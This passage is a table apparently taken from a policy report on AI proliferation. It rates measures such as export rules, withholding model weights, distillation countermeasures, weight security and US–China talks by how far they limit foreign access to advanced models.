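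| China's draft export rules | None on China | Could deny foreign states some new models | Could remove some future open-weight teachers | None |
| Withholding weights | None | Denies foreign states that model, but probably not China | Teacher available only through its developer | Makes theft more attractive |
| Data filtering | None | Adds work, which a capable state can do | Teacher has less to pass on | None if the closed model is unfiltered |
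| Staged release | None | Delays access | Delays use of an open-weight teacher | None |
| Platform moderation | None | Hinders small groups, but not a state with its own copy | None | None |
| Action against distillation | None | None | Raises the cost; useless if the teacher is open-weight | None |
| Protecting weights from theft | None | None | None | The main obstacle, though the best attackers may overcome it |
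| Limits on buying Chinese models | Small loss of income for Chinese developers | None | None | None |
| Faster patching | Reduces harm from hacking | Reduces harm from hacking | Reduces harm from hacking | Reduces harm from hacking, and may help prevent the theft |
| US–China talks | No limits so far | Could restrict future releases | Could reduce the supply of open-weight teachers | No limits so far |
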